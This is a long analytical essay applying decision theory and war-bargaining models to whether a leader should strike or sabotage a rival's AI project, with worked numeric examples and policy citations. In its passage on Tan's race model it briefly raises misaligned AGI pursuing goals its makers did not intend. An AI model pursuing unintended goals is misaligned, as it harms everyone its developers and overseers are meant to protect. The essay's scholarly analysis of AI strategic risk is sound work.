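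Sabotage is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Slowing a training run is nearly reversible if the intruder can stop without being noticed, so the leader may need less evidence before trying it. The basic theory also applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices, and economists have argued over how far it extends to decisions about how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

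Waiting must also give the leader a chance to learn something useful. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a separate requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A leader who will know no more in six months than today is only postponing the same gamble. For some problems, the uncertainty may never go away. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, saw experts continually revising their assessments of the social costs of global warming, but little sign that the uncertainty was resolving. AI forecasts have also changed a great deal without the experts converging, so a new estimate next spring might change the leader's p without making it any more certain.

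Waiting for more information is worthwhile only if the leader is willing and able to act on it. If s is 0.4 or less, the simple rule never recommends a strike, so proof that the AI is decisive would not change the decision, though better information about s might. Politics can also prevent information from changing a decision. One reader in the second Crooked Timber discussion claimed that the governments that invaded Iraq in March 2003 expected that further weapons inspections would only weaken their case. If so, more inspections had no value to those governments, however informative the results.

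Finally, the window must stay open, which the example simply assumes.

These conditions help to distinguish rational delay from a bias towards inaction, though the two can look the same for months. A leader with a good reason to wait should be able to name one finding that would lead to a strike and another that would lead to dropping the plan. A leader with p = 0.9 gains nothing by waiting for the weak signal, because even if no warning comes, p falls only to 0.77, which is well above the break-even point, and the leader should strike anyway. Waiting and then striking only if a warning comes would be worse still, with an average loss of 53 against 40 for striking at once. At p = 0.1, a warning raises p only to 0.28, which is still below the break-even point, so a leader who waits for one has already decided not to strike, though they may find it easier to describe the decision as a delay.

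A long delay alone isn't evidence of bias, since there may be new information worth waiting for each time the decision comes up. *The Risk of War* (Gauthier, 2023) models two countries contesting a resource whose value changes at random. Although both are inclined to preempt, they may put off war indefinitely.

### A rival that responds

The example also treats the rival as passive, with p fixed at 0.6 whatever the leader does. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) analyses a game in which a country suspects a weaker enemy of building a nuclear bomb. The enemy chooses whether to build the bomb and, if it doesn't, whether to open its facilities to prove it. The stronger country sees an imperfect intelligence signal and then decides whether to attack.

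They find that better intelligence makes the stronger country less aggressive, even after a report that a bomb exists. In a wide range of cases, the enemy is more likely to build when the other side's intelligence is poor, so better intelligence reduces the danger as well as detecting it. In the example, investing in better spies could lower p itself, which would make the option worth more than in the simple calculation.

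But in one possible outcome of the game, the enemy builds nothing but still refuses inspection, and the stronger country attacks even though its intelligence correctly reports that nothing was built. It attacks because it can't be sure the report is correct. The model also covers only limited strikes on a weak state, so it is only a loose guide to an attack on a nuclear power.

A rival might also use the delay to attack first. *Dynamics in Art of War* (Sandroni and Urgun, 2016) models two sides that can each start a war in any period. Their odds of victory change at random each period, and both sides see the odds before deciding whether to attack. A side that waits may get better odds later, but so may its enemy. A more patient commander waits longer for an even better moment if the side's odds are always good, but attacks sooner if they are always poor, because the enemy will otherwise choose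 the moment. Against a sufficiently aggressive enemy, it can make sense to attack even when the expected result is a loss.

This model leaves out the main worry about a rival's AI, because nobody in it grows steadily stronger. But it suggests that waiting is safer for a leader whose country is secure in the meantime. A great power whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike is probably in that position today, at least until the rival's AI makes those weapons less likely to survive.

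### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Arrow and Fisher's planner could leave the land wild for another year and lose nothing permanent. Pollution is different, because it accumulates while the government waits. Pindyck describes two kinds of irreversibility. Firms can't recover the money they spend on equipment to cut emissions, which is a reason to wait until the government knows more. But the damage from pollution may also be permanent, which is a reason to act before it happens. A leader considering a strike is in a similar position, with the war in place of the spending and the rival's AI in place of the pollution.

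*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which waiting is only slightly better than acting now. A government can pay $2 billion now to end emissions of a pollutant, or decide in ten years. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, that will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and the policy will be worth its cost only at $30. Acting now would prevent $2.5 billion of damage on average, so it passes an ordinary cost–benefit test by $500 million. Waiting is still better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the government will never need to spend the money.

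That result assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer and acting immediately becomes the better choice, by $162 million.

Greater uncertainty, by contrast, favors waiting. When Pindyck widens the possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton but keeps the average the same, waiting is worth $506 million more than acting now, and still $341 million more if the pollutant lasts longer. Under what he calls a "good news principle," if the average is unchanged, the value of waiting depends only on the regret that the government avoids if the damage turns out to be small. For the same reason, L dropped out of the perfect-signal calculation.

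Suppose that, in the strike example, a decisive project does some permanent damage during the six months of waiting, for instance because the rival uses early versions of the AI to steal military secrets. With a perfect signal, waiting is still the better choice as long as that damage is below about 27, but with the weak signal, damage of about 5 is enough to make striking now better. A leader with poor information therefore has to be nearly certain that waiting is harmless to justify it.

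Theory alone doesn't settle whether irreversible spending or irreversible damage matters more. Pindyck reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad that if a policy has no unrecoverable costs, faster learning about permanent pollution is a reason to pollute less at first, but if some costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty could favour polluting either more or less. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that irreversible spending often matters more than irreversible environmental damage, which would favour waiting. But he revisits that finding for cases in which damage becomes irreversible at a tipping point, and these seem closer to the case of a rival's AI than slowly accumulating damage does. In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (2014), he and David Finnoff describe a policymaker who has to watch both an economic and an environmental threshold.

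The economist John Quiggin thinks waiting is clearly better when the irreversible act is a war. In a 2004 blog post, *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, he argues that any formal estimate leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of. Surprises are generally unpleasant, so estimates tend to be too optimistic, especially for poorly understood undertakings such as war. The results of waiting a few months are much easier to describe, he says, because the threat will either grow or fade. At worst, the government has to fight later with a less favourable balance of forces.

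This argument is separate from option value, since it would apply even if no information were coming. In the example, it means that C = 40 is probably too low. If C were actually 60, a leader with p = 0.6 would have no reason to prefer striking now to never striking.

Will Ambrosini, a reader of Quiggin's, objected that the argument depends on which course counts as the status quo. George W. Bush thought leaving Saddam Hussein alone was the uncertain course, since nobody knew whether weapons might reach terrorists. The objection is stronger for AI than it was for Iraq. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that some superweapons may be impossible to foresee, and if they are right, an estimate of L leaves out unpleasant surprises just as an estimate of C does. Quiggin also assumes that a government that waits can still fight later, even if on worse terms, but a leader who fears decisive AI can't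 count on that.

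## What if the chance to strike disappears during the wait?

While a leader waits for better intelligence, the rival might finish its system, move its computers underground, or develop defences that make an attack hopeless. If the leader then learned that the AI was decisive, it would be too late to strike. Let q be the probability that the chance to strike disappears during one period of waiting. In the earlier calculations, q was zero.

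Losing the chance to strike wouldn't matter much if the two governments could settle the dispute by agreement. The rival could promise never to use its AI for coercion, and the leader could offer trade or territory in return. Much of the modern theory of war is about why such bargains fail.

### Why a promise of restraint may be worth little

War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of the disputed goods should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why rational states might fight anyway. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its later strength, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out how large the change in strength has to be for this problem to cause war.

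In Powell's model, two states divide a territory that yields a benefit of 1 every year. Either can start a war, which permanently destroys a fraction d of the territory's value and leaves the winner with all of the rest. Suppose d is 0.2 and each state has an even chance of winning today. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year to each, so both would rather split the territory evenly.

Now suppose everyone knows that one state's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year. From then on it can get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting, so it will accept nothing less, leaving the other state at most 0.28. The declining state can still get 0.4 a year by fighting now. The rising state would be willing to promise it 0.45 a year forever to avoid a war, but next year it would gain by breaking that promise. Even handing over the whole territory this year wouldn't make up for a permanent fall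 from 0.4 to 0.28, provided that the declining state cares enough about the future. So the declining state attacks, although neither side has misjudged the other.

If both states are patient, this happens whenever the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), is larger than d. With d = 0.2, the increase must be more than 25 percentage points. The speed of the rise also matters, because a slower rise gives the declining state more years of good terms before its position worsens.

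The same formula implies that if war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to justify it, because the required increase would be more than 100 points. This is somewhat reassuring about all-out nuclear war, but less so about a limited strike, which a leader might expect to destroy far less. Delaney thinks that commitment problems, more than secrecy about capabilities, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

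An agreement on AI could also shift the balance of power. If the leader keeps the peace by allowing the rival more advanced chips, the rival will be stronger at the next round of talks. Powell shows that this needn't cause a war as long as each concession shifts the balance only a little. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession greatly increases the rival's power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. In AI, the equivalent might be allowing the rival enough chips to cross a capability threshold, if one exists.

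Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem, and may lead to war sooner. In Powell's example, Britain grew more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler, and went to war in 1939 when its doubts had largely gone. Similarly, if a leader waits for better intelligence on a rival's AI, that intelligence may provide a reason to attack.

### When nobody is sure that power is shifting

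In Powell's model, states know exactly how much stronger the rising state will become, but real governments have to guess. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in standard models without this uncertainty. That supports the view that doubt restrains leaders, but the model may fit AI poorly, because past capabilities would be an unreliable guide to a technology whose main danger is a break with the past.

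Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reach a less peaceful conclusion in *Known Unknowns* (2014), where the rising state itself decides whether to invest in weapons that will shift the balance of power once they are ready. Its opponent receives an imperfect signal of that decision, then either attacks or lets the weapons mature. If the opponent could see the investment perfectly, there would be no war, because the rising state wouldn't arm knowing it would be attacked. If the rising state can hide the investment, it is tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons only when they are ready. The opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the rising state is arming.

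Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to wage it against a country that isn't arming. This is probably because an effective threat deters most of the countries that would have armed, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent. In the running example, a high s makes a strike look more worthwhile, but it could also make mistaken strikes more common.

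This model doesn't fit AI well. Most countries don't build nuclear bombs, but great powers are unlikely to forgo training large AI models, which have ordinary commercial uses. The leader therefore can't infer from the rival's investment alone that it is seeking dominance. Even if the leader knew exactly how much the rival was spending, p might barely change.

Bas and Coe (2016) add the passage of time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. One state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme, and the other imperfectly observes its efforts and progress from one period to the next. The two can agree a nonproliferation deal. If they don't, the watching state waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. If the weapon arrives first, the watching state loses its chance to attack. It then makes the smallest offer that the new nuclear power will accept, and Bas and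 Coe prove that no war follows.

Waiting until late makes sense because a programme that stalls never requires a war. But the watching state doesn't control when the programme advances or when it learns of the advance. It may discover a finished weapon, face a crisis over a programme that has made little progress, or fight what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war. The obvious remedies can also backfire. Better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to attack may discourage one country from building a bomb but encourage another, according to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of their paper in Chicago Policy Review.

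A leader worried about a rival's AI project would probably also like to watch closely and strike late. That works only if the last stage before success is long enough for the leader to notice it and act. A nuclear programme may take years to get from its first enriched uranium to a usable weapon. If an AI project went from useful to decisive in a few weeks, a leader who waited for that stage would have almost no time left to strike.

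### Adding a closing window to the example

Return to the leader who puts p at 0.6, with L = 100, C = 40, s = 1 and a perfect signal due in six months. Striking now costs 40. If the window stays open, waiting costs 24, as before. If it closes, the leader can't strike whatever the spies report, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Waiting therefore costs

24 × (1 − q) + 60 × q = 24 + 36q.

That is more than 40 once q is above 0.44. With the weak signal, which misses 30% of decisive projects, the expected loss from waiting is 38 + 22q, so striking now is the better choice once q rises just above 0.09.

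These thresholds are far apart because the perfect signal saves 16 on average by preventing needless wars, while the weak signal saves only 2. A leader waiting for the perfect signal can therefore accept a much larger risk that the window will close. Spread over six months, a q of 0.44 means a risk of about 9% a month, and a q of 0.09 means about 1.6% a month. A leader relying on the weak signal would need to know whether the monthly risk was 1% or 2%, and it is hard to imagine an intelligence agency that could tell the difference.

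The window also changes how sure the leader has to be. With a perfect signal on offer, striking now is better if

p > C / (C + (L − C)q).

| Chance that the window closes (q) | Cost of waiting, perfect signal | Cost of waiting, weak signal | Belief needed to strike now, perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 27.6 | 40.2 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 31.2 | 42.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 0.57 |
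| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0.40 |

(The two middle columns assume p = 0.6.) In the last row, the leader must strike today or never, and the required belief returns to the simple rule's 0.40. It never goes lower. A closing window can remove a reason to wait, but it can't justify a strike that is a bad idea on its own merits. A leader who puts p at 0.3 should not strike, even if there will be no later chance.

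L matters again now that the window might close. It didn't affect the value of a perfect signal when the window was certain to stay open. With L = 200, striking now is better than waiting for the perfect signal if q is at least 0.17.

A strike that might fail weakens the case for hurrying, because the leader loses less if the window closes. If a strike has an 80% chance of working (s = 0.8), striking now has an expected loss of 52, and waiting for the perfect signal has an expected loss of 36 + 24q, where q is the chance that the window closes during the wait. Striking now is therefore better only if q is above about 0.67. Delay can also lower s while the window stays open. If the attack is certain to work today but would have only a 70% chance in six months, waiting for the perfect signal has an expected loss of 0.6 × (40 + 30) = 42, slightly more than the 40 from striking now.

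The calculation so far assumes that the window is equally likely to close whether the project is harmless or decisive. With a perfect signal, losing the chance to attack a harmless project doesn't matter, so the relevant probability is that the window closes on a decisive one. Suppose that the window closes in half of the cases in which the AI is decisive and in none of the others. The overall q is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is below 0.44, and the formula gives an expected loss from waiting of 34.8. The true expected loss is 0.6 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100) = 42. A leader who used the overall rate instead of the rate for decisive projects would therefore wait when it was better to strike.

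### One more delay

Six months is seldom the end of the matter. The spies may ask for another six, and each request can look as reasonable as the previous one. If q is 0.2 in every period, the chance that the window has closed after five periods is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For the leader with p = 0.6, the cost of waiting depends on how long the perfect signal takes to arrive:

| Periods until the answer arrives | Chance that the window has closed | Expected cost of waiting |
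|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31.2 |
| 2 | 36% | 37.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 41.6 |
| 5 | 67% | 48.2 |

Waiting two periods is better than striking at once, but waiting three is worse. A leader who always expects the answer next period never considers the figure of 48.2. At every meeting, the leader compares 31.2 with 40 and postpones again.

The arithmetic at each meeting is correct, but the leader is wrong to keep believing the promised date after it has slipped several times. If the answer has a fixed chance of arriving in each period, waiting is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 31%. A leader whose advisers have failed three times in a row to deliver a promised answer has some reason to think the chance is lower than that. If the window is still open, the leader should ignore the time already lost and decide again with a more realistic estimate of when the spies will know.

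### What would close the window on an AI project

A government that fears an attack can protect itself by no longer depending on a few vulnerable sites. The RAND study that Clark discusses recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" to make preventive attacks less tempting. Once the rival has them, an attack would achieve little, so war should be less likely. But war could become more likely while the rival is still building them, because the leader can see that it is losing its chance to strike.

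A rival can copy its model weights to other sites faster than it can fortify a data centre with concrete. Once those copies exist, bombing the main data centre no longer destroys the model, so the best time to strike might be before training finishes, when the leader knows least about what the model can do.

Rapid self-improvement would remove the chance to strike differently, by leaving too little time to plan an attack after the first convincing evidence. It is also the clearest case in which the chance disappears mainly for dangerous projects, since a harmless project wouldn't improve that quickly. A rival might also use AI that isn't yet decisive to find the software flaws that saboteurs rely on, or to coordinate its air defences. If it starts with the flaws, the chance to sabotage the project may disappear before the chance to hit it with missiles.

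Other facts could preserve the chance to strike. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges that if the United States led China and AI advanced to superintelligence over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough might take China by surprise, but IAPS would find such a breakthrough surprising after years of fairly steady progress. Rendall and colleagues also say that superintelligence might develop slowly after AGI, giving states time to adapt. As long as the most capable systems need enormous data centres to run as well as to train, copied weights are of limited use without access to one.

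Slow deployment also helps. According to Clark, if AI spreads gradually through the economy and the armed forces, leaders may feel that they still have time to catch up. In the example, that lowers q, because the leader can still act after the rival finishes its model but before the model gives it a military advantage.

Recent events suggest that q is higher than a leader would have assumed a year ago. If the AI Futures Project is right that an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, AI could progress much more during a six-month wait next year than it did in six months of 2025. But the forecast covers the speed of research, and includes little about how fast a rival could move its computers underground and nothing about how fast an army could use the results.

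A leader can also reduce the harm that would follow from losing the chance to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Such preparations would lower L, and at L = 60 the perfect-signal leader with p = 0.6 should wait even if the window is certain to close. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of threats of preventive war.

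### Is the leader or the laggard likelier to attack?

In the revised version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely, but they find preventive attack somewhat more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. This reverses the standard picture, in which a country that has fallen behind attacks before it is too late.

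Their framework has four variables, which match the running example fairly well. The first is the character of the expected shift in power, which covers p, L and the speed that determines q. The second is how effective the available attacks would be (s), and the third is what they would cost (C). The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as open war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger. A leader who thinks the rival would never use its advantage has a much smaller L.

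According to Clark's account of the RAND study, an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Such leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without a general war. A leader has to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain why the overall probability is low.

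Uncertainty might explain why a government with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly, though this explanation is an inference, not a finding of Burdette and Demelash. The government with AGI has seen what the technology does for its own economy and armed forces, while the other has to act on a forecast. Suppose both face L = 100, C = 40 and q = 0.2, and both expect a perfect signal in six months, so each should strike at once only if p is above 0.77. The government with AGI attacks because it puts the probability of danger from a second AGI at 0.9, while the government without AGI puts p at 0.5 and waits.

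But differences in power would produce the same pattern even without any difference in knowledge. AGI might give its owner better cyberweapons, which raise s, and better defences, which lower C. The owner would also be striking a weaker state. However, the owner may have less to fear (a smaller L), because a rival that catches up restores a balance and doesn't necessarily dominate anyone.

If a country that is behind holds back because it is weak, better intelligence about the other side's AGI won't make it more aggressive. But if doubt is what restrains it, it could become dangerous soon after the doubt goes. RAND's abstract of Mueller's paper treats the transition as risky both before and after AGI emerges, which is compatible with either explanation.

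### Games of sabotage and games of haste

Two recent sets of models suggest that competition makes it very hard to keep waiting, though only one is about attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

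Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. It is surprising that repeated play does this, because it often helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later for cheating. It probably fails to help here because a breakthrough could leave the victim unable to punish anyone, which is the commitment problem again. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

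In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, but that is the point in dispute in the running example. With C at 40 and p at 0.3, an open strike leaves the attacker worse off than not striking. Root's result is therefore more convincing for deniable sabotage, where C may be small, than for missile strikes.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which each country decides when to deploy its own AGI, not whether to attack. Waiting allows more safety research. If a country deploys too early and its AGI is misaligned, pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, the catastrophe harms both countries alike. In Tan's model, the severity of the catastrophe doesn't change when they deploy, though one would expect a worse catastrophe to make both more careful.

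Suppose AGI is worth 60 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, deployment costs 10, the chance of a safe outcome is 50%, and each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The country that deploys first can expect 30 − 50 − 10 = −30. The other can expect −50, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe and has no chance of the gain, so each hurries to be first despite the expected loss. If each would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the figures become −80 and −100, and being first is still better by 20. Tan calls the range of conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

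The result depends on the second country getting almost nothing and on its rival going ahead regardless. Tan contrasts it with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the benefit of being first. That model describes countries choosing whether to race, while Tan's describes countries already racing. Tan compares the payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves for future research when it is best to deploy and how much the option to wait is worth.

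The cost of war, C, still counts in full in a decision to strike, because a leader who holds back avoids, at least for now, the war that the strike might have started. In Tan's race, the cost of the catastrophe drops out because holding back doesn't protect a country from it. Tan makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons, where a country that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

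The shared danger does affect the decision to strike in another way. Tan shows that a country that considers itself more careful than its rival has an additional motive to deploy first, which grows with the size of the catastrophe it expects the rival to cause. A leader who thinks the rival is less careful would likewise have an additional motive to attack, because the strike might also prevent an accident that would harm everyone. In the example, this raises L, and when q is above zero, a larger L lowers the belief needed to strike now, so the leader most worried about careless AI could be the least willing to wait.

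## Does dislike of unknown odds favour waiting or striking?

An intelligence chief asked whether the window is closing at 1% or 2% a month might answer that nobody knows. The calculations so far require a single value for each unknown, so a leader whose advisers disagree has to average their estimates. But many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one whose odds they have to guess, even when both seem to offer the same chance of winning on average. Economists call unknown or disputed odds "ambiguity" and this preference "ambiguity aversion".

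Ambiguity aversion may lead a leader to put off a war because its odds are unknown, or to attack because the odds of doing nothing are also unknown.

Nobody can work out p, the probability that a rival's AI is decisive, from past cases, because no AI has yet let one great power overpower another. Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity have the same problem. In September 2026, well-known figures in AI were putting that chance at 10%, 20% or more. Gunitsky (2026) objected in *We're all going to die?* that, without past cases to work from, such percentages express personal confidence and give an illusion of precision.

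### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961) made ambiguity, or unknown odds, famous. It described choices in which many reasonable people neither follow the standard theory of rational choice nor wish to. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi 2013) sets out Ellsberg's most cited example. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet $100 on drawing a red ball than on drawing a black one. The chance of red is exactly one in three, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two in three.

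The experimenter then offers a different pair of bets, one that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, which has exactly a two-in-three chance of winning.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers betting on red to betting on black should think red more likely, and adding yellow to both bets can't change that. Yet in the second pair the same person bets as if black were more likely. In both pairs, the person prefers the bet whose odds are known.

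Ellsberg thought that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of someone's information. The leader whose two advisers put p at 0.7 and 0.05 has information that is not unanimous and probably not very reliable.

### Three rules for a leader without a single probability

Suppose the advisers can agree only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.7. As before, decisive AI causes a loss of L = 100, a strike causes a loss of C = 40 and is certain to work, and the leader must strike now or never. Never striking has an expected loss of between 10 and 70. Striking has a loss of 40 whatever p is, because it removes the danger, so in this version of the problem the strike is the bet with known odds.

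A leader who uses the midpoint, p = 0.4, is indifferent, since both choices cost 40.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), gave a formal basis to a more cautious rule. The leader calculates each option's expected result under the probability least favourable to it, then picks the option with the best worst-case result. The worst expected loss is 70 from never striking and 40 from striking, so this leader strikes. The "one percent" reasoning before the Iraq war was similar but cruder, because it treated a small chance as a certainty, while the worst-case leader assumes a probability no higher than 0.7.

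The worst-case rule gives the more reassuring estimates no weight. In the "smooth" model that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, the leader gives every possible value of p some weight, but penalises large expected losses more than proportionally. Suppose that 0.1 and 0.7 are equally credible and that the leader squares each expected loss before averaging. Never striking then scores (10² + 70²) / 2 = 2,500, the square of 50, so the leader treats it as an expected loss of 50. Striking has an expected loss of 40, so this leader prefers to strike, as a leader using the worst-case rule would. With a milder penalty than squaring, the figure for never striking would be closer to 40, while with a very severe one it would approach the worst-case figure of 70.

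Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. In his model, they keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability they consider possible. Striking is worse than waiting at p = 0.1, where it loses 40 to prevent an expected loss of 10, so Bewley's leader waits. John Maynard Keynes had argued in 1921 that some probabilities can't be compared. In his example, someone going for a walk may be unable to say whether rain is more likely than not.

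These rules lead to very different tolerance for the cost of a strike, even though every leader has the same information:

| Rule, with p between 0.1 and 0.7 | The leader strikes if C is below |
|---|---|
| Bewley | 10 |
| Midpoint | 40 |
| Smooth, squaring the expected losses | 50 |
| Worst case | 70 |

Bewley's leader waits because the evidence doesn't settle the matter, not because waiting has better odds. The decision therefore depends heavily on what counts as the status quo. Under the same rule, a leader who inherits a campaign of sabotage against the rival's data centres would continue it until stopping looked better under every probability.

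*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the Bewley and worst-case rules in one theory that uses the same set of probabilities for both. A choice is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result is at least as good as the alternative's. At C = 40, the strike is subjectively rational but not objectively rational. The leader could order it without being inconsistent, but would have no argument that would persuade an adviser who puts p at 0.1.

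All of these rules assume that the advisers can at least list the possibilities. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) maintains that no one knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it. The economist George Shackle designed a theory in 1949 for situations like this, in which new possibilities keep occurring to people. In his theory, people judge a course of action by the one possible gain and the one possible loss that most hold their attention, allowing for how surprising each would be, rather than by averaging over outcomes. A vivid briefing about a disarming first strike might sway such a leader more than any change in p.

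### When the strike has unknown odds too

The worst-case leader attacked because C was known. Suppose instead that C could be anywhere from 5 to 75. The midpoint is still 40, so the midpoint leader is still indifferent. But the worst-case leader now holds back, because the worst case is 75 for striking and 70 for never striking. The smooth leader also holds back if 5 and 75 are equally credible, because striking then counts as about 53 and never striking as 50.

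A range that wide is quite plausible. In the invented distribution of responses used earlier, C depends mainly on the chance of a major war, and it passes 70 when that chance is above about 22%. So the worst-case leader's decision depends on whether any credible adviser would put the chance of a major war that high.

Doubt about whether the attack would work has a similar effect. If p, s and C can vary independently, the worst-case leader strikes only if

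highest p × lowest s × L > highest C.

This is the simple rule from the beginning, applied with the highest estimate of the threat and the most pessimistic estimates of the strike. If the highest estimate of p is 0.7 and C = 40, the leader holds back when s might be below about 0.57. A leader who can't rule out complete failure never strikes, however dangerous the rival's AI seems, because a failed strike leaves the danger in place and adds a war. Bewley's leader uses the lowest p instead of the highest, which makes the test much harder to pass.

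Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes one way AI itself could make s more ambiguous. If AGI makes it easier to break into military networks, commanders may not know whether an enemy has compromised their systems, or whether a failure is sabotage or an ordinary fault. He thinks this could mildly favour peace if both sides are about equally exposed, because it makes starting any complex operation riskier.

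When the unknowns are linked, the worst-case rule can compare losses that rest on contradictory assumptions. Earlier, p and C both depended on how nuclear states react to a severe blow. If they take nuclear risks to defend themselves, the leader loses 10 by never striking and 64.5 by striking. If they tend to back down, the leader loses 70 by never striking and about 28 by striking. A leader who follows the worst-case rule compares 64.5 with 70 and strikes, even though the first figure assumes that nuclear states take those risks and the second that they back down. A leader who gave the two possibilities equal weight would expect to lose 46 by striking and 40 by not striking, and would hold back.

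### When waiting is the ambiguous choice

Once the leader can wait for information, the chance that the window closes, q, is another unknown. For the leader who puts p at 0.6, with C = 40 and a perfect signal due in six months, waiting has an expected loss of 24 + 36q. If q could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, that loss is between 27.6 and 49.2. At the midpoint it is 38.4, slightly less than the 40 for striking now, so a leader who uses the midpoint waits, while one who plans for the worst case compares 49.2 with 40 and strikes.

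Bewley's leader waits, because a strike today would be worse than waiting if q were 0.1. But the leader attacks later if the signal shows that the AI is decisive and the window is still open, because holding back then means a loss of 100 and striking a loss of 40 under every remaining probability.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2011), Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang applied the worst-case rule to decisions such as when to invest or close a business. They found that ambiguity can likewise hasten or delay the decision, depending on whether the results of carrying on are more ambiguous than the results of acting. They also show that someone extremely averse to ambiguity may do best to ignore option value and invest as soon as the expected benefits exceed the cost. Similarly, in the strike example, a worst-case leader who can't rule out q = 1 returns to the simple rule, with a break-even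 belief of 0.40.

Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki, in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2007), studied a firm whose profits after investing are ambiguous. Unlike ordinary volatility, greater ambiguity makes the chance to invest less valuable, yet the firm still tends to postpone, since investing would tie it to profits whose odds it doesn't know. (The title refers to Frank Knight, who is often credited with the idea that some uncertainty has no probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Knight thought people would form an estimate and act on it anyway.)

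A leader who fears an unpredictable war is in much the same position as this firm. A leader who expects a clean strike to end the matter, but has no idea how long a strike will remain possible, has more reason to strike soon.

Ambiguity also changes what intelligence is worth. Return to the range of 0.1 to 0.7 for p, and let the window stay open. For the midpoint leader, waiting for the weak signal, which catches 70% of decisive projects and gives false alarms for 20% of harmless ones, reduces the expected loss from 40 to 28. That is a large gain. But look at what one report does to the whole range:

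| What the spies report | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A warning | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| No warning | 0.04 | 0.47 |

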